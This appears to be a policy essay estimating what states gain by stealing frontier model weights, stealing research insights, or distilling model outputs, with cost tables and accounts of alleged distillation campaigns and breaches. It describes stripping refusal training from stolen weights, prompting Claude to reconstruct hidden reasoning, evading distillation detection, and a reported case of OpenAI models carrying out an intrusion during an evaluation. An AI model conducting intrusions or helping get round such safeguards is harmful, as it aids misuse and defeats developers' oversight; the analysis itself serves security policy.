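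A weight file is the finished product rather than a drawing of it, and a copy is exact, so the thief doesn't have to train the model again. Someone copying an engine, by contrast, has to cast the turbine blades again and may get them slightly wrong. The developer needed tacit knowledge to produce the weights, but the thief can use them without understanding why they work.

This reply holds for running a stolen model but not for building the next one. Choosing experiments and noticing when a training run is going wrong both take experience, so a thief that wants to keep improving on the stolen model needs its own research programme.

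### What it takes to run one copy

The thief needs software to run the model's calculations in the right order and divide them among many chips. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing*, one participant guesses that a thief with only a labelled list of numbers would need anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. The upper figure is for a model with many unfamiliar design ideas, which the thief would have to reinvent. The participant considers this scenario unrealistic because anyone who can take the weights can probably take some of the code.

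Getting a stolen model to run takes work, even with good information about it. The same participant recalls that it took a fair amount of effort to get Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, working properly, even though people had a paper describing it and a faulty version of the program. A state whose chips differ from the developer's would also have to adapt the software to them.

The hardware is easier to estimate. A suitable example is Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (essentially its weights) according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The chips must hold all of these in memory, plus the intermediate results for each request:

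> chips for one copy = parameters × bytes per parameter × 4/3 ÷ memory per chip

The factor of 4/3 assumes that intermediate results take up a third as much memory as the weights. The next table assumes 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, as on Nvidia's H100, a rent of $2 per chip-hour, and eight chips per server. It scales power use from the earlier figure of 73 megawatts for 50,000 chips.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Chips | Rent per year | Power |
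|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 terabytes | 24 | $0.4 million | 35 kilowatts |
| 1 | 2.8 terabytes | 48 | $0.8 million | 70 kilowatts |
| 2 | 5.6 terabytes | 96 | $1.7 million | 140 kilowatts |

Developers often store each weight in fewer bytes to save memory, at some risk to quality. Closed models may be larger or smaller than Kimi K3, but running one copy should take dozens or hundreds of chips, not tens of thousands. Buying the 48 chips instead of renting them would cost the thief about $2.7 million at Epoch AI's price for a complete data centre, well below the $10 million ceiling for an OC4 theft.

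One copy can answer many requests at once. If the 48 chips produce a total of 20,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes) per second, the copy would write about 1.3 billion words a day, at $0.0013 per thousand tokens. The word count uses the ratio in RAND (2024) of about four tokens to three words. The figure of 20,000 is an assumption, and real installations vary widely, but the resulting cost is consistent with RAND's estimate of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens for 2024 models.

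### Uses that need only a few copies

An intelligence agency could do a lot with one copy of a stolen model. Even if the model wrote nine words of hidden reasoning for every word of its answers, one copy could give each of 1,000 analysts about 130,000 words of answers a day.

Cyber operations don't need much computing either. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had models try to work their way through a simulated company network. An attempt that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000.

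A state that steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer watching what it does or cutting it off. The state could pay for access to a closed model instead, but the developer can see what its customers do. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Customers can also lose access. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to get licences before it gave foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

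It would avoid them with an open-weight model too, so theft is worthwhile only if the closed model is sufficiently better. In cyber operations the difference can be large. Woodward and Rogoyski report a British and American government test in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off the American developers' system-level safeguards, so the results are closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer gets.

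A thief who takes the weights leaves those safeguards behind, because the filters that block dangerous requests and the staff who ban suspicious users are part of the developer's service. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily. Reversing it takes far less computing than training a model, because the thief only has to adjust an existing one. Banerjee lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as possible uses for a model without its safeguards.

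A state might also steal a model to study it. If a rival's armed forces or companies rely on the model, the thief can look for inputs that make it fail and test them in private as often as it likes. This stays useful as long as the rival keeps using the model, even if better ones appear.

Theft probably helps most with this kind of work, where a few copies of the model are enough, secrecy matters and a modest difference in capability may determine whether an operation succeeds.

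### Mass deployment

On the same assumptions, a state would need about 386 copies of a stolen model, running on 18,500 chips, to give 100 million people 5,000 words each a day. If the model produced nine hidden words for every visible one, the state would need about 185,000 chips, which would draw 270 megawatts and cost roughly $10 billion with their data centres. These requirements would be the same if the state had built the model itself.

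People and companies also have to learn to use a new technology. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) argues that the usual measures of China's technological strength, such as patents and research spending, overstate that strength because they leave out how well new technology spreads through the economy. If that is right, China's economy would gain less from a stolen model than the model's test scores suggest, although an intelligence agency could still use the model well.

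Mass deployment would also make the theft hard to hide. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the phrase on a suspicious foreign service. He doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access, since large AI companies can run models more cheaply. He thinks other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he isn't sure.

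### How quickly the advantage disappears

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

The average gap in 2026 was eight points on that index. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months, not four. The two measures can differ because companies release models at intervals. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) but above OpenAI's eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0).

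The true delay may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise the four-month figure to nearly eight months.

Open-weight models are further behind in cyber capability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months.

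Individual tests can give a very different impression. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but trailed both at developing attacks that exploit flaws. A thief who only wants to find known flaws might gain nothing from stealing either American model.

An older open-weight model can also be good enough. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. To an agency that already has such a model, a stolen one is worth only the additional operations it makes possible.

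### What one copy is worth

A rough estimate of a stolen model's value multiplies the benefit per month by the number of months for which it is still better than free models:

> value = monthly benefit × (lead at release − months until the theft − months until the model is in use)

If the part in brackets is negative, the value is zero. Suppose a frontier model is worth $100 million a month more to a state than the best open-weight model, and the state needs one month to get it running. The table uses Epoch AI's four months for general capability and 6.5 months, the middle of its range, for cyber capability.

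| When the theft succeeds | General use | Cyber use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month after release | $200 million | $450 million |
| 3 months after release | $0 | $250 million |
| 12 months after release | $0 | $0 |

The last row matters because RAND's OC4 category allows up to a year for an operation. An agency that began on the day of release and took the full year would get the model eight months after free models had caught up with it in general capability and more than five months after they had done so in cyber capability. The year, like the budget, is an upper limit, and some operations would be much faster.

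The formula overstates the value of stolen weights because it keeps the monthly benefit constant until the lead is gone. If the benefit instead fell steadily from $100 million a month at release to zero after four months, a model put into use two months after release would be worth only $50 million. An OC4 attempt costing $10 million would then need a 20 per cent chance of success to break even, compared with 0.2 per cent if the theft replaced OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute. For a state that would not otherwise have built a model, using development cost to value a theft can therefore overstate its value a hundredfold.

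Limits on outgoing data also look more useful given how long they make a theft take. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes 116 days to copy, which is almost the whole four-month lead. A file the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter would take 324 days. A company could fail to notice such a slow theft and still lose very little, though compression would shorten the transfer.

### Lasting access

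An agency can start before a model is released, spend a year getting into the company's systems, and then copy whatever model is new at the time. It may also be able to keep its access afterward, since RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

If the company releases a new model every three months and each copy is worth $200 million, four copies in a year are worth $800 million. But the agency risks discovery whenever it moves a large file. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of failing and ending the access, the agency would get about 1.8 copies on average, worth $355 million, compared with an average of $140 million for a single attempt. If the chance were 70 per cent, staying would add much less, raising the average from $60 million to $85 million.

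Lasting access may therefore be worth more than one copied file, especially at a company with weak monitoring. It also gives the agency a reason to be patient, since the agency could lose the chance to take a better model later if it copies an ordinary one now.

### Unreleased models and faster research

One file could be worth as much as a year of access if the company hasn't released the model. Epoch AI measures the open-weight delay from public releases, so it doesn't count any time a company spends using a model internally before release. If a company used a model internally for six months, the model would be ten months ahead of open-weight models when it was finished. A thief who copied it one month after that and had it running a month later would have eight months of use before open-weight models caught up. In the example, that would be worth $800 million, the same as all four released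 models combined.

This is less of an exception than it appears, because an outsider may not know the model exists. The thief most likely to copy it in its first month already has access to the company.

If a stolen model speeds up AI research, its results can stay useful after free models catch up, because the thief can build on them. Banerjee imagines a stolen internal model that makes AI research five times as fast, which he thinks could help a lagging country leap ahead. The gain would depend on how much of the research the model can speed up. If half the time is spent waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, making the other half five times as fast cuts 100 days of work to 60. The thief would then make 6.7 months of progress in four months, a gain of 2.7 months. If waiting took up 90 per cent of the time, the gain would be only about ten days.

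Research can also use a lot of inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. A few copies of a model, each running on 48 chips, might be plenty for an intelligence agency but far too few for a large research programme.

A single stolen file could be worth more than years of access to ordinary models, but mainly to a state that already has a strong research programme and many chips. Even that state might not overtake the company it stole from. The company would still have the same model, probably with more chips to run it on, and could use it to build a better one, which the thief would then have to steal too.

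## Copying research knowledge and model outputs instead

The two main alternatives to stealing weights are stealing algorithmic insights and distilling a model's answers. American developers and officials say that Chinese companies have been distilling American models on a huge scale since at least late 2024.

### How research knowledge leaks

For their 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on AI research and security and applied RAND's framework for model weights to algorithmic insights. They list 44 attack vectors, most of which come directly from RAND's study of weights. Six are new, including tampering with training data so that the finished model leaks secrets. The other five involve people: approaching former employees, drawing a researcher into conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from inside the building, and surveillance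 from outside it.

The experts worried most about people. Staff may accidentally reveal an insight at a conference or a party, and firewalls can't prevent that. Some methods, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems, seemed feasible even for amateurs (OC1) because they rely on the defender's mistakes and require little skill.

Limits on outgoing data hardly help either. A program of 50,000 lines takes up about two megabytes. At 38 kilobytes a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 300 days to copy, but the program would take less than a minute.

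The study defines five insight security levels, matched to the same five tiers of attacker as the levels for weights. The main measure is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people know a whole technique. At the top two levels, researchers might have to work in isolated, shielded rooms and accept limits on their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to interfere with research more than the equivalent rules for weights, because researchers have to discuss ideas to do their work. An AI coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may also reveal to one employee information meant to stay within another compartment.

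### What a year of progress saves

For language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take this estimate from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Over a year, it amounts to a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8. If a thief's methods are some months behind the leader's, and the thief steals everything the leader has learned in that time, then

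> cost of the run with stolen insights = cost without them × 2^(−months of progress ÷ 8)

The table applies this to a training run of $490 million, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4:

| Progress stolen | Cost of the run | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $291 million | $199 million |
| 12 months | $173 million | $317 million |
| 24 months | $61 million | $429 million |

A thief who stole a year of progress would still have to pay $173 million for the training run, but the run would need less chip time. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, which is 205 days on 50,000 chips. With a year of stolen progress, the same chips would need about 72 days. A state that can't buy enough chips might value the saved chip time more than the saved money.

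A whole year of progress is a lot to steal, however, because the eight-month halving time reflects many techniques, and one overheard conversation would reveal only a few of them. Some of the others would be public anyway. If the thief could learn six months' worth of progress from publications, that alone would cut the cost of the run to $291 million, and the theft would save only a further $118 million, bringing it to $173 million. The halving-time estimate also ends in 2023, before reasoning models, and progress may not have continued at exactly the same rate.

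On the other hand, the table leaves out savings on experiments, which made up most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A thief who knows which ideas work can skip many of the failed experiments. The thief can also use the same insights in later models, until the insights become public or better ones replace them.

### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, from 2015, the student model learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A teacher that gives "cold" a 70 per cent chance and "chilly" 20 per cent teaches the student more than one that only answers "cold". Customers of a closed model normally get only the finished text. Distillation by outsiders is therefore mostly a way of producing training data, as Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*.

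Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes two further ways a rival can use another company's model for reinforcement learning. The model can generate tens of thousands of tasks or grade answers during training.

The student model has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, and it learns only how the teacher responded to the questions people asked it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now heads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't take an entire model. The student must already be a competent language model, which normally means its developer has trained it on trillions of words of other text.

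The most useful outputs have also become harder to get. A student model can learn how to solve a problem from a reasoning model's intermediate steps, but closed models no longer return them, according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on post-training. Anthropic says DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. These steps may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but they could still be good training material.

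### What the accusers allege

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to two senators in June, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. A news report on the letter, carried by Euronext, dates that campaign from 22 April to 5 June.

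| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account. An ordinary programmer could easily make that many requests in a day, which is presumably why Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill.

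Anthropic's evidence against the first three companies includes IP addresses, and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic has shared technical details with other developers and the authorities, but its post contains no records that an outsider could check. It also competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. Some of the exchanges may have been ordinary use, since a reseller mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. But other developers have made similar complaints. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

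The American government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, blamed mostly China-based actors. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a much more detailed notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies name the same four companies plus StepFun and Z.ai, and say they took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, a weaker claim than saying it gave the orders.

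Some dates in the notice are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, as the agencies note, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". In a statement quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, the Chinese embassy in Washington called American "hyping" of distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. Neither statement addresses the numbers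 of accounts and exchanges.

Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state newspaper Global Times that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to kick away the ladder (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). The technique is common, but Anthropic's complaint is about rivals that open fraudulent accounts and use Claude to train competing products, which its terms forbid.

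### What the queries cost

The 28.8 million exchanges in the Alibaba campaign would have cost between $0.7 million and $3.6 million if each produced 1,000 to 5,000 tokens of output, at $25 per million tokens. Both the output length and the price are assumptions, and Anthropic charges different prices for different models. At $15 per million tokens the range would be $0.4 million to $2.2 million, and at $75 it would be $2.2 million to $10.8 million.

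The sum leaves out the cost of the questions, which can be much longer than the answers because a coding agent sends the model large amounts of code and earlier conversation with every request. If the average request contained 20,000 tokens at $5 per million, the input would add $2.9 million. The company would also have to pay resellers and the staff who write the questions and discard bad answers. But the NSA, CISA and the FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A reasonable guess for the whole campaign is $1 million to $10 million, not including any training of the student model.

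The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the true cost of data obtained by distillation. If they mean the price of the queries, including it would probably add little. The output from the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost less than $20,000, even at 5,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek also used other companies' models, but a hundred times as much output would still have cost less than $2 million. The research and experiments that DeepSeek left out of its figure probably cost much more.

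American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs developers billions of dollars, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Most of that must be lost business, since the queries themselves are worth so little.

A $10 million distillation campaign pays for itself if it replaces about 2 per cent of a $490 million training run. Companies would have good reason to distil even if it transferred only a little capability, so the size of the campaigns is poor evidence of how well they work.

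### How much capability gets across

NSA, CISA and FBI argue that distillation is the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement", citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Toner thinks distillation clearly helps, but that public information doesn't show how much, and that it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly. She also credits their researchers with genuine innovation. The White House memo conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

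The volume of data supports Toner on one point, that distillation on this scale can't replace pre-training. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the Alibaba campaign would have produced 144 billion tokens, or about 108 billion words. That is roughly 5 per cent of a two-trillion-word training set, and frontier developers use sets of several trillion words. Distillation could still supply a large part of the data used in post-training, which needs much less.

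The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5. But in the British and American governments' test of a simulated cyberattack, K3 completed about 40 per cent fewer steps than the leading American models. If K3 did learn from Fable 5, this suggests that much of Fable 5's hacking ability did not transfer.

That result probably understates what distillation can do in other fields. The agencies list software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking, among the skills Moonshot sought. Anthropic's safeguards also block many dangerous requests, so a distiller would have had fewer answers of that kind to learn from. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July, so Moonshot could only have used the data in the last weeks of training.

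The newsletter Interconnect suggests that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distil more than some other companies because they are independent and short of good data, while AI teams inside large technology groups can get data from the groups' other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, one such group, doesn't fit this explanation well. If the accusation is correct, a leading model's answers are useful even to a company with plenty of its own data.

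Chinese developers also distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds that the teacher models in this year's technical reports are usually versions of the developer's own model, each trained further in one field. DeepSeek built V4 by combining such specialists into a single model. Distillation described in a technical report therefore needn't involve copying from a competitor. But these reports are weak evidence that no copying took place, since a company is unlikely to document its use of fraudulent accounts.

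Properly measuring how much the American models' answers helped would require training the same model twice, once with those answers and once without. Only the accused companies can do that for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result.

### Making distillation harder

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' advice to developers, which is to verify customers' identities more strictly and look for accounts that are active around the clock. Developers can also give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or inconsistent answers, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them.

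Toner warns that such measures are likely to affect legitimate customers too. Suppose 25,000 of a developer's five million accounts are fraudulent, and its detector flags 90 per cent of them but also 1 per cent of honest accounts. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones, so more than two thirds of the accounts secretly given worse answers would be honest.

The legal risk to distillers has been small so far. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that unauthorised distillation breaks a developer's terms of service, but that existing export controls don't cover it. The Treasury Secretary has since threatened sanctions. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the plan the government had announced by May would frighten China's AI companies.

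### The three routes compared

| | Weights | Algorithmic insights | Model outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of obtaining them | Up to $10 million for OC4, up to $1 billion for OC5 | Almost nothing for a careless remark, up to the same budgets for well-guarded secrets | Perhaps $1 million to $10 million for the largest known campaign |
| Main risks | Failure, or discovery and loss of access | Arrest of insiders, incomplete or outdated knowledge | Blocked accounts, spoiled answers, possible sanctions |
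| What the copier gets | One complete model | Methods for many models | An imitation of selected skills |
| Earliest opportunity | Before release | Before the model exists | Usually after release |
| Computing still needed | Inference | Experiments, a cheaper training run, inference | A base model, further training, inference |

An intelligence agency that wants to use a leading model in secret needs the weights. Training another model on the leading model's outputs would produce a worse one, and the agency normally couldn't start collecting those outputs until the developer released the leading model. Distillers can react quickly after a release. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

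Distillation suits a company that already has a reasonable model and wants to improve it cheaply. The company can start from an open-weight model if it doesn't want to pay for pre-training. Armed forces may benefit too. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army have published work on distilling American models' reasoning, including some on avoiding detection.

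Research insights are worth most to a state with capable AI companies but too few chips, because they let it get more out of each training run. A country that doesn't train large models would have little direct use for them, although it could sell them to one that does.

A thief with the weights can also distil much more effectively than a customer. The thief can see the hidden reasoning and the probabilities for every token, and nobody can cut off the thief's access. One copy of a model the size of Kimi K3, running on 48 chips at the speed assumed earlier, would take 17 to 83 days to write as much as Claude is assumed to have written in the Alibaba campaign. Renting the chips for that long would cost between $38,000 and $192,000, about a twentieth of the estimated bill for Claude's answers.

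## What has been stolen so far, and what earlier espionage achieved

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of any AI model's weights. That broader claim is now doubtful, because in November 2026 a company that runs models for other businesses reported that intruders had gained access to some weights.

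Fireworks AI, which has more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October. In the first, someone used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying this affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Secrets are the digital keys that let one program use another. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the data compromised in the second breach.

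Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open-weight models, whose original weights are already free, so the intruders probably got versions that customers had adapted. Fireworks doesn't seem to have said whose weights they were. The breaches look like ordinary crime. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the first to a well-known group that hacks for money. After the second, a hacker used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a coding tool, and Uber had to warn almost 150,000 drivers that someone had stolen their personal data.

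### Leaks

Weights had leaked from developers before, without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French developer Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it and that the model was old.

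Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks are poor evidence of how well either could keep an intruder out. They do show that a developer has little control over a copy someone else holds.

### What Congress has asked

In April 2026 Senators Grassley and Banks sent the same letter to nine AI companies. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and had a policy of telling the government about threats. Axios's *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) reports that the senators also asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights, and wanted answers by 20 May.

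On 30 September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights illegally. This was a more useful question, because failed attempts would show whether states are trying at all, which the absence of known successes can't. Alper quotes Khanna's warning that a Chinese theft could wipe out the American lead in one click in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story in French translation. No company appears to have published an answer to Khanna or to the senators.

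### The closest cases

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed this in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data.

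The most serious criminal case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied confidential documents about the company's AI data centres to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. While at Google, Ding was also involved with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. Google did not begin to question him until December 2023, about 19 months after he started copying. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

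Other cases are still allegations. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before he was due to join OpenAI. Prosecutors have charged the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 over a hidden audio recorder, but no court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models carried out the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The incident is relevant to what future attackers could do with such models, but it isn't an example of a state or a criminal stealing a model.

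The OpenAI hacker and Ding took knowledge rather than weights, and neither needed anything like the $10 million budget of an OC4 operation. But these are the cases that somebody noticed. An employee who copies documents leaves a trail that identifies him, and a court can try him. A foreign agency that works carefully from abroad is much less likely to be detected, so the known cases probably overstate insiders' share of the problem.

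### Why there is no confirmed theft

If an OC4 operation could replace billions of dollars of spending, it would be a good bet even with a small chance of success. It is therefore a little surprising that no such operation is known.

One possibility is that a state has succeeded and nobody outside knows. If several thefts have taken place, and each has the same independent chance of becoming public, then

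> chance that none is public = (1 − chance that each becomes public)^(number of thefts)

| Successful thefts | If each has a 10% chance of becoming public | If each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |

The 10 and 30 per cent figures are only illustrations. With either figure, one or two thefts could have happened without being disclosed, but ten would be unlikely to all stay secret unless the chance of disclosure is very low.

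A theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and discloses it, and neither is certain. In 2023 a Chinese group read American officials' email in Microsoft's cloud, and the State Department discovered this before Microsoft did, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. A company that notices a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did for over a year. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. Governments may also know more than they publish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put part of its November report on Chinese AI models in a classified annex.

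There is some evidence that Chinese companies have not secretly obtained stolen model weights. Anthropic alleges that several have used fraudulent accounts to collect millions of Claude's answers, which a company that had Claude's weights would have little reason to do. However, an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model to itself, and the companies would then behave as they do now.

Good defences may have stopped some thieves. They plausibly explain why criminal gangs have not taken a frontier model, because some developers promise to withstand such attackers. They are a less convincing explanation in the case of states. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights against the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and Bengio and colleagues warn that AI data centres may not be able to withstand them. Limits on outgoing data could still have stopped some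 state attackers. Companies have little reason to announce a failed theft, since they would have to admit that a spy had been inside.

States may also not have wanted the weights enough to steal them. Gekker and colleagues write that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage", which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail by about four months. A state willing to wait gets most of the benefit of a released model for free. This explanation fits the years before 2025 better than the present, because earlier models could do much less of an agency's work. It also doesn't apply to unreleased models.

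For companies that want to catch up, distillation is easier and cheaper than stealing a model's weights. The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Criminals also have an easier option, which is to steal a customer's access to a model and resell it. Greig cites Google investigators who saw stolen access run up charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before the victims cut it off. A gang that can sell access doesn't need terabytes of weights or the chips to run them. But neither distillation nor stolen access gives an intelligence agency private use of the best closed model.

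Fear of punishment seems the weakest explanation on its own. Chinese contractors have broken into American government laboratories and gone on hacking for years, and criminal charges have little effect on people who never leave China. A state might expect a harsher response to the theft of a frontier model, such as sanctions or retaliation, but there is no precedent. It may worry more about losing its access. Outsiders couldn't distinguish an agency that was waiting for a better model from one that was deterred.

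Companies and criminals probably behave as they do mostly because they have easier routes and would gain little from stealing a model. Public evidence can't show whether intelligence agencies are waiting, have failed or have succeeded in secret.

### What would settle the question

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Undetected success | A defector, or leaked files, describing a closed model that an agency runs itself |
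| Effective defence | Company records of many intruders who got inside but failed to copy the weights |
| Low value | An agency's lists of requests that name AI companies but ask for other things |
| Easier routes | More attempts on weights after developers make distillation harder |
| Fear of consequences | Intruders who could have copied the weights and didn't, or orders to stay away from them |

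Full answers to Khanna's questions would help most in testing the effective-defence explanation. If the companies had recorded dozens of serious attempts on their weights, low value and fear would both look much less likely as explanations. If they had recorded almost none, either few people had tried or the companies had failed to notice, and their records couldn't show which. An intelligence agency's files are better evidence, because they show what it wanted as well as what it got. Historians have such files for two Cold War espionage programmes.

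### East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, kept a database of the information its foreign sources sent. The database lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1970 and 1989, or about 26 a day, each with its date and the source's code name, according to the Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

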